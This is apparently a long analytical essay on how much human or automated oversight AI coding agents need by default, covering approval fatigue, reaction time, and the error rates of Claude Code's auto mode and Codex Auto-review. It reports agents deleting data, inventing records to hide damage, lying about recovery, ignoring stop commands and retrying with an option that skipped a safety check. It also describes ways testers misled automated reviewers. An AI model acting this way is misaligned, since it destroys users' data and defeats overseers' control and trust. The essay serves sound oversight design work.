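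The tests have to be believable. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system but that its images sometimes look unrealistic. A test request to wipe a database would similarly stand out in a session about spelling mistakes, so the team would overestimate its catch rate. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses, which should look more natural. They also suggest measuring the effect of workload by having people judge past cases with plenty of time, then comparing those judgements with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

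A team can estimate its own version of Turan's curve by planting test requests at random points in the queue. It would need about 80 tests early in the queue and 80 late in it to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. At the ten tests a week suggested earlier, that would take 16 weeks. More frequent tests would give a faster answer but take reviewers' attention away from real requests.

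The results can also be unfair to individual reviewers. Alves and colleagues point out that a system that sends the hardest cases to the best reviewer will make that person's record look worse. They suggest giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases from time to time and judging reviewers on those.

A team can compare two defaults by measuring how much review each one needs to reach the same standard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while the other needed 29.6%.

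Planted requests test only what happens to actions that reach a reviewer. To find harm among the actions that went ahead without approval, someone has to thoroughly check a random sample of them. If all 300 in a sample are harmless, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 actions of that kind are harmful. That is ample for the file edits in the example, but not enough to stop asking about deletions on the shared server, where asking is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 280 deletions are harmful.

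## What does defaulting to weaker oversight gain and risk?

Letting unclassified actions go ahead makes sense if few of them do irreparable damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that the company's customers built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

At that rate, about 80 of every 10,000 actions would be irreversible. If a reviewer needs one minute per question, asking about all 10,000 actions takes 167 hours, while asking about only the irreversible ones takes an hour and twenty minutes.

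A weaker default probably saves less than one would estimate from the 0.8% figure, which covers every kind of action. A default applies only to actions that no rule has classified, and these may be riskier than average. Anthropic also relied on a Claude model to judge which actions were irreversible, and for privacy reasons its researchers couldn't inspect the customers' data themselves.

Requiring approval before an action often adds little when the action is easy to undo. A user sees the same change whether they approve a file edit beforehand or review it afterward, so they are about as likely to spot a mistake either way. Reviewing it afterward also lets them run the changed program before judging the edit.

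Weaker oversight also lets a person judge a series of actions together. Huang points out that a record could list forty-seven approvals without showing where they were leading. A user asked about forty branches one at a time might find each deletion reasonable, and realise only from the full list that the agent is emptying the server. Someone who is watching can also step in at any time, including when the system would never have asked.

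Finally, a weaker default reduces approval fatigue. This may leave people with more attention for serious requests, although Yan's experiment suggests they don't always use it that way.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's study also looked at how people supervise Claude Code. In late 2025 and early 2026, the product still asked for approval by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

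Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to watching for trouble. It concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that advice. But its explanation is reasonable, because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt.

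The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Only 11% of its stops were for approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer the user a choice of approaches.

Interruption rates don't show how often users catch harmful actions. Suppose an agent works for 1,000 turns, ten of which include a harmful action, and the user interrupts 90 turns, a rate of 9%. The user might have interrupted all ten harmful turns. If the interruptions had nothing to do with harm, the user would have interrupted only about one of them.

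The reasons for interrupting don't settle the matter either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include preventing harm, though some of the corrections may have prevented it, and the list leaves out about a third of interruptions.

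The comparison between new and experienced users also has problems. People who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and Anthropic notes that they may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Both trends are averages over all sessions, so the extra interruptions may not have come from the sessions without approval. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

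Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this fall as a sign that the agent can handle more autonomy, and the rise in interventions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but the number of interventions is then a poor measure of oversight, since either a rise or a fall can be a good sign.

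Many people who stop approving an agent's actions don't monitor it instead. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% said they review changes step by step. Among Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in some way in at most 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

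People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that this makes people miss failures. They had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the software missed.

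*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first of the two experiments in more detail. The 24 participants worked in ten-minute blocks, each with 16 malfunctions at unpredictable moments, and had ten seconds to correct any that the software missed. In one group, the software's reliability was constant, and it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of the participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half. In the second group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

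The people whose software varied in quality were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose software was consistently good or consistently mediocre caught far fewer, with no significant difference between the two. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The people whose software had been consistent then improved, but never caught up with the others.

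In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the software was. Having other work made participants poor monitors. This is a problem for a weaker default, because much of its benefit is that users can do other work while the agent runs. A programmer who gives the agent their full attention may well catch its mistakes, but then saves little time.

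The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for someone supervising an AI agent. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the steering and fuel, which probably made them neglect the gauges more. But even the better software missed one malfunction in eight, and people tend to miss rare problems more often than common ones. A malfunction on a gauge is also much easier to see than one wrong name in a page of commands.

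### Losing track of the agent's work

A person who does check on an AI agent may no longer understand what they see. They need what researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on and grasping what it implies. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is hard to maintain because AI agents rapidly produce so much material, including their reasoning, tool choices and changes of plan. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had given up reading an agent's reasoning because it took too long. One said that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

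People therefore take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, monitored it in real time and reviewed the results. According to Mitchell and colleagues, they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

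*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) shows how badly the second shortcut can fail. In the study, 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a stated requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they had the requirements, the code and a way to run it. They still left 43 of the 71 hidden defects in place, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

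Better programmers found more of the defects, with beginners resolving 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which is another reason not to assume that Anthropic's experienced users are better at catching mistakes.

Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

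That study covers review of finished work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to monitoring, since its 22 participants watched recordings of an agent using websites. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate visitors, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each participant did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's agent, Operator, on eight others. They could pause the recordings, or skip them if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

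People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising Operator than when working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. With the ticked box, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Supervision can therefore work, but the comparison doesn't show how much the people contributed, because Operator avoided many of the manipulations by itself.

People supervising the agent also tended to look only at the item or page it had chosen, and noticed slightly fewer manipulations than when working alone. They often stepped in when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, but otherwise mostly accepted its choices. When it asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, they almost always examined what it was doing. This suggests that a few well-placed requests can direct people's attention more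 effectively than general watching does, though nobody in this study had faced hundreds of them.

A larger study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared four ways for its 48 participants to supervise an agent on live websites. The choice of method had a clearer effect on how many problematic actions participants encountered than on whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based methods, but participants did not become correspondingly better at intervening. Successful intervention depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like it called for a decision.

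### Is there time to stop it?

Even an alert person may notice too late. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists timely intervention as one of four components of effective oversight. How much time a user has can be worked out from three quantities:

- W is the time between the start of an action and the moment when nobody can undo it.
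- G is the time between one look at the agent and the next.
- S is the time the user then needs to understand the problem and stop the agent.

If the harmful action starts at a random moment between two looks, then

chance of stopping it in time = (W − S) ÷ G

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. For someone who watches constantly, G is close to zero, and they succeed whenever W is longer than S.

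The table applies this, with invented times, to a user who needs 20 seconds to react. It assumes that every look reveals the problem and that the agent stops as soon as the user tells it to. In the branch examples, the agent is deleting 40 branches it should have left alone.

| Action | Time until nobody can undo it | User watches constantly | User looks every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local edit, with the old version kept for a day | 24 hours | In time | In time |
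| Email, sent at once | None | Too late | Too late |
| Email, held for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | In time | In time in 2% of cases |
| Branches deleted one every 3 seconds | None for each branch, 2 minutes for the series | Saves 33 of 40 | Saves about 3 of 40 on average |
| Branches deleted by a single command | 2 seconds | Too late | Too late |

A weaker default suits the local edit because the user has plenty of time to act. The main danger is that nobody ever notices a mistake, as with the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

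A user has no time to stop an email unless the system holds it before sending it. A 30-second hold is enough for someone who is watching, but the system would have to hold each email for 5 minutes and 20 seconds to give a user who checks every ten minutes an even chance of stopping it. An agent that answers urgent messages may not be able to wait that long, in which case asking the user before sending may be the only way to prevent the harm.

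The result of deleting the branches depends on the agent's method, and the user can't count on the agent to choose the slower one. But if the server keeps deleted branches for a month, either method is as safe as the local edit, as long as someone notices the deletion in that time.

Real users may often be slower than the one in the table. In the drone experiment described earlier, a drone waited 264 seconds on average when the operator hadn't noticed its problem. By then, the agent would have sent the held email and finished deleting the branches. Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, so someone who checks every ten minutes will mostly be reviewing finished work, though they may think they are monitoring the agent.

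Once it is too late to prevent harm, a team can only repair it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes repairing the harm that agents do as a neglected problem. A team that adopts a weaker default should therefore test whether it can restore a deleted branch before relying on that ability.

### Two incidents

Huang's essay recounts two cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and lighter oversight failed to prevent the damage. The essay is a secondary account, and two cases are too few to show how often such failures happen, but they show what the supervision lacked.

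In the first, an entrepreneur spent days building software with a coding agent from the company Replit, using a database of business contacts. He set limits and wrote the most important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and added 4,000 invented users, which Huang says was to cover the damage. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent falsely told him it was impossible.

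Huang doesn't report the product's settings but says that no single action triggered a hard stop, so in effect the default was to let the agent proceed. The entrepreneur's limits were instructions to the model, and nothing outside the model seems to have enforced them.

Stronger default oversight would plausibly have helped. The entrepreneur's trust in the agent was already fading, and a request to delete more than a thousand records would probably have alarmed him. But the request would have had to specify what the agent was about to delete, since he might have approved an unexplained command.

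The agent also made later review less useful. It wrongly told him that the deletion was irreversible, and its invented records made the database misleading about what had happened. Under a weaker default, people therefore need backups and logs they can check without relying on the agent's account.

In the second case, a researcher at Meta gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she approved. Her instruction was the only thing requiring the agent to get her approval. According to Huang, the agent's memory system lost that instruction. The agent then began deleting messages in bulk.

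She noticed while it was still running, as monitoring is meant to ensure. She sent several commands from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept going until she shut down the process manually. In the terms used above, G was short enough, but S was much longer than she had reason to expect.

A stronger default would very probably have prevented this if software outside the model had enforced it, for example software that let the agent read and label messages but required her consent for each batch of deletions. Repeating the instruction more firmly would still have relied on the agent's memory. A stop button that shut down the process directly would at least have saved the messages the agent deleted while she was telling it to stop.

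## Can an automated reviewer handle the uncertain cases?

In both incidents, no check outside the model examined the deletions before they ran. A team that wants such a check but has no person available can use a second model as an automated reviewer. It judges the actions that the rules don't settle and allows or blocks each one, usually within seconds. The two best-documented examples are Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review, an option in OpenAI's Codex. Most published figures on these tools come from the companies that sell them.

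### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's account of the design, many actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files without review because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those edits. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

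Claude Code's automated reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so Claude Code spends the extra time and money only on actions the first stage flags.

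The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a command, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions there (prompt injection).

When Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and command results, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. When given only the commands, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Under the arrangement Anthropic chose, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

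According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code blocks an action when the classifier returns no usable verdict, for example because its reply is garbled. This is a strong default for the automated reviewer's own failures.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions: 10,000 from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases of overstepping, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

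| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, real overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all the ordinary actions were harmless, the second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40. It can add misses but cannot reduce them, because it reconsiders only actions that the first stage flagged to block.

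The 17% is about 9 misses in 52 cases, which leaves a wide range of possible true rates. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ = 9/52 is the observed rate, n = 52 is the number of cases, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier might therefore miss 1 overstep in 11 or nearly 1 in 3.

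That range accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so they don't include oversteps that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 1 action in 100 is harmful. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage removes about 800 false alarms and adds about 10 misses, so it prevents about 77 false alarms for each extra miss. It is worthwhile if a miss is less than 77 times as bad as a false alarm.

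In the earlier examples, a question counted as a loss of 5 units, minor harm as 50 and severe harm as 10,000. If a false alarm also counts as 5, the second stage is worthwhile for minor harm, which is 10 times as bad, but not for severe harm, which is 2,000 times as bad. A team might therefore want the strict first stage's decision to be final for deletions from a shared server. This assumes the error rates are the same for every kind of action, and Anthropic hasn't published separate rates for each kind. The loss from a false alarm may also be less than 5, because a block doesn't necessarily interrupt anyone.

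### Why a block differs from a question

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user but doesn't wait for a reply. It also tells the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. If the blocked action was deleting branches from the shared server, the agent might delete only the branches on the user's laptop and report that it left the others alone.

If the user meant only the laptop, blocking the agent gives the same result as asking the user, without the wait. If they also meant the server, half the job stays undone until they notice. Asking would have let the agent find out what the user wanted, but after a block it still doesn't know.

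Sometimes the agent can clear up the uncertainty itself. Anthropic's documentation describes a rule for commands that delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If the classifier can't see what the variable contains, it blocks the command because it can't determine what would be deleted. The agent can then find the folder's name and resubmit the command with the name written out, which lets the classifier evaluate it without anyone having to answer a question.

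The agent can't supply a missing permission itself. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. Each approval normally covers only one action. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This saves time, but an agent that has misunderstood the request may get further before anyone corrects it.

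An agent may also try to get around a refusal. In a case from Anthropic's log, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Because telling the agent to respect blocks may not be enough, Claude Code also counts them. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it returns to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action it asked about.

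Harmless work would rarely reach these limits by chance. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to collect twenty blocks, and the chance of false alarms on any three given actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. In practice, false alarms come in clusters. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. A person can supply that information, so handing over to one makes sense in that case too. But the limits don't catch actions that the classifier wrongly allows, because only blocked actions count toward them.

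### OpenAI's Auto-review

When Auto-review is on, a second Codex agent decides, instead of the user, whether the first may act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's product manual page *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval.

This automated reviewer sees more than Anthropic's. It reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can occasionally look up a missing fact. The extra context should help it judge whether an action makes sense, but also gives a persuasive agent or an attacker more opportunities to influence it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

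In the sample of 10,000 actions described earlier, the automated reviewer denied seven of 720 requests. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore answered three questions instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues put the usual reduction at roughly 200-fold, but it depends on the work and on how much the sandbox allows.

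When the automated reviewer denies an action, the agent may continue only by a materially safer route. Otherwise, it has to ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

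Trębacz and colleagues give three catch rates, measured mostly on synthetic cases:

- **90.3% for overeager actions**, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.
- **99.3% for prompt injection.** This covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the rate falls to 90.2%. The researchers say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deserve a block.
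- **96.1% for the hard version of MonitoringBench.** A run counts as caught if the automated reviewer would have rejected any of its actions, which is easier than catching the one that does the harm.

These figures aren't enough to conclude that Auto-review is better than auto mode, because the test sets differ and synthetic cases may be easier than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic leaks but 17% of the real oversteps, though the difference may also be due to the kind of harm involved.

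Trębacz and colleagues also found that Auto-review allowed 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves. They present this as a measure of usability, and it shows that the reviewer seldom interrupts their work. It is weaker evidence that the decisions were right, since some of those employees may have approved requests without reading them.

OpenAI says Auto-review offers no guarantees. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent could ruin the project's own files without any review. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

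### Comparisons with human reviewers

Anthropic's strongest evidence for auto mode is the study described earlier, in which 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode did equally well late in a session. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two figures in this table follow by subtraction.

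| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. This kind of human review would therefore add little as a second check, although the 5% is based on only six refusals.

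The study tested whether a reviewer recognises a clearly dangerous command, a task that suits the classifier. The classifier is weaker at judging consent, where a real user has a large advantage because they know what they meant by "clean up old branches". The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little chance to use this kind of knowledge. The study is good evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers better than an inattentive person does, but it doesn't show who is better at judging an ambiguous request.

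A second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Anthropic had a model grade the sessions for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least 7 on the severity scale described earlier, such as deleting rows from a production database.

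Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so users who followed the advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval. That alone could make manual approval look more dangerous. But auto mode users may have run longer tasks, with more opportunities for harm, which would bias the result the other way.

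Grading only flagged sessions causes a separate problem. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 24 contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they also flag 976 harmless sessions in auto mode but only 357 under manual approval, serious harm appears in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged manual-approval sessions, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. It could avoid both problems by assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions.

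### Tests by outside researchers

Anthropic also arranged two tests by other companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

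The second company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This shows little about the classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with permission checks off. The result for Codex is more informative, since Auto-review cut the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published these results.

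An independent test followed in October 2026. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, argue that an automated reviewer can't judge a command from its text alone. In their example, a user asks an agent to remove the build files and rebuild the program, and the agent proposes the standard command for this. Depending on a file in the project, the command deletes either the build files alone or the source code and its history as well.

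Their own system, Caper, runs the command before judging it. It takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command there with no network connection, and records what happens. A model then reads a short report of the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command read any passwords, and compares them with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. The researchers call this consequence-aware approval.

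They compared it with auto mode on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary request leads to harm if the agent carries it out naively. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
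|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper, in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because both setups ran inside Claude Code with the same models. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching harmless command in 3.9% of the twin tasks, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

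This test didn't use the models that Anthropic's customers normally use. The classifier ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic first ran the classifier on its own Sonnet 4.6 and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. The exact figures for auto mode therefore may not apply to the product. But the failure on hidden harm probably does, at least in part, because Claude Code doesn't give the classifier the contents of project files that the agent has read, so even a better model couldn't check them.

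In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, predicted effects helped the approving model prevent harm, but only observed effects helped it recognise harmless commands. When the model saw only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it also received its own prediction of the effects, based on the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the effects Caper observed, harm was 7.8% and the model blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

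The evidence is limited because Wu and colleagues designed the hidden-harm tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses, and such tasks are presumably rare in ordinary work. They also ran each task only once per system. They corrected SABER's scoring, but Caper had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring too. Caper added about half a second to each allowed command, on top of the typical 3.2 seconds the model took to decide.

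Running a command first also works only if its effects stay inside the sandbox. Restoring a snapshot can't bring back branches deleted from a remote server. With the network switched off, Caper would detect the agent trying to contact the server, but it couldn't determine whether the user wanted those branches deleted. Running the command first therefore helps much more when the consequences are unknown than when the permission is unclear.

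Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the project folder, where Codex wouldn't ask for approval by default.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. At launch, it described auto mode as a safer alternative to turning off permission checks, but still recommended running it in isolated environments.

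On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual plans and the Team plan from 14 August. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

By November, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) reports the same for the 12 November version, but relies on that documentation. People who had already chosen another mode can keep it, and companies can turn auto mode off. Manual approval is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law, and for most runs without a user present.

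OpenAI has gone less far with Auto-review, which users or their companies select in the settings. By the end of April 2026, it accounted for most of the tokens used in the desktop app within OpenAI.

Anthropic's argument for auto mode changed over time. In its account of the design, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approved every action carefully. In its August announcement, Anthropic instead compared auto mode with manual review by typical users, and concluded that it did as well or better on every measure tested. Both claims can be true, because many users weren't careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

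### A weaker default or a different kind of oversight?

If strong oversight means that a person consents before the action, auto mode is weaker than manual approval. In the off-switch game, the machine has reason to defer to a person because the person has information about their own preferences that the machine lacks. A second model lacks that information too, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent, just as the models tested by Kaddour and colleagues agreed on wrong predictions. If the classifier allows a harmful deletion, there is no record that anyone agreed to it.

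But unlike monitoring and later review, auto mode can stop an action before it does harm, such as sending an email that nobody could recall. It also isn't subject to fatigue, as human reviewers are. While it is on, Claude Code suspends the broadest permissions that users have written, such as a rule that allows every Python command. The classifier therefore reviews commands that those users' manual approval settings would have let run unseen. Auto mode is clearly stronger for the quarter of sessions that used to start with no checks.

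The disagreement comes from confusing whether a check happens before the action with whether a person makes it. Auto mode still checks before the action, but without a person. That is a good trade when the main uncertainty is whether a command is dangerous and the person would have approved it by reflex, but not when the danger depends on what the user meant and the user would have read the approval request.

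A team can make different choices for different actions. Auto mode still asks the user about any command covered by an explicit "ask" rule, so a team could require a person's approval for deletions on the shared server. Suppose the classifier catches 83% of harmful deletions, each harmful deletion would do 10,000 units of harm, each question to the user counts as 5 units, and nothing else would stop or undo the damage. If the user would catch 80% of what the classifier misses, asking is worthwhile when more than about 1 deletion in 270 is harmful. If the user would catch only 5%, like the paid testers, the threshold rises to about 1 in 17.

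An "ask" rule matches a command as written, so it could miss the same deletion inside a script. The classifier would still review the command that runs the script, but it might not see what the script deletes.

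## What should the system do when nobody answers?

Suppose a team adds an "ask" rule, so that Claude Code needs a person's approval for deletions on the shared server. The agent asks at 11 pm, after the user has gone to bed. The rule requires approval but doesn't specify what the agent should do if nobody answers. A strong default is therefore incomplete until somebody sets a timeout action.

If silence counts as consent, as it does under HiveMQ's built-in setting, the strong default becomes a weak one whenever the reviewer is away. An agent that asks at night will then usually be allowed to act, even if an attacker has hijacked it. If silence counts as refusal, the agent can't do harm by acting, but its inaction may cause harm.

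### Five responses to silence

Leaving old branches in place overnight does almost no harm. Delay matters more when an online shop's server is running out of disk space and the shop slows as the disk fills. The agent could free some space by deleting a folder of old files, but it can't tell whether anyone still needs them.

| Response | Old branches | Failing server |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing is lost, but the task stays open | The shop gets slower until someone replies |
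| Refuse | Nothing is lost, and the agent can finish its other work | The shop may stop working |
| Proceed | A colleague may lose work | The shop keeps running, but someone may lose files |
| Ask someone else | A colleague may know which branches matter | An engineer on call may reply in time |
| Take a reversible step | The agent lists the branches for the morning | The agent pauses the overnight reports that are filling the disk |

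Waiting can also make the agent's request out of date. A user who approves the deletion at 9 am is approving a list the agent made ten hours earlier, and a colleague may have started using one of the branches since then. The agent should check the list again before acting on a late answer.

Asking someone else works best when the agent lacks a fact. A colleague may know whether anyone needs the files, but can't say what the user meant by "clean up", and may not have the authority to approve the deletion.

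A team can choose between refusing and proceeding by comparing the expected harm of each. In the notation used earlier, proceeding causes p(1 − m)H of harm on average. With p = 0.02, m = 0.2 and H = 10,000, that is 160 units for either deletion. If leaving the branches for a day causes 1 unit of harm and letting the shop fail causes 2,000, the agent should refuse in the first case and proceed in the second. The team should make this comparison in advance for each kind of action, because an overconfident agent would underestimate p and proceed too often.

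### An office assistant with a five-minute limit

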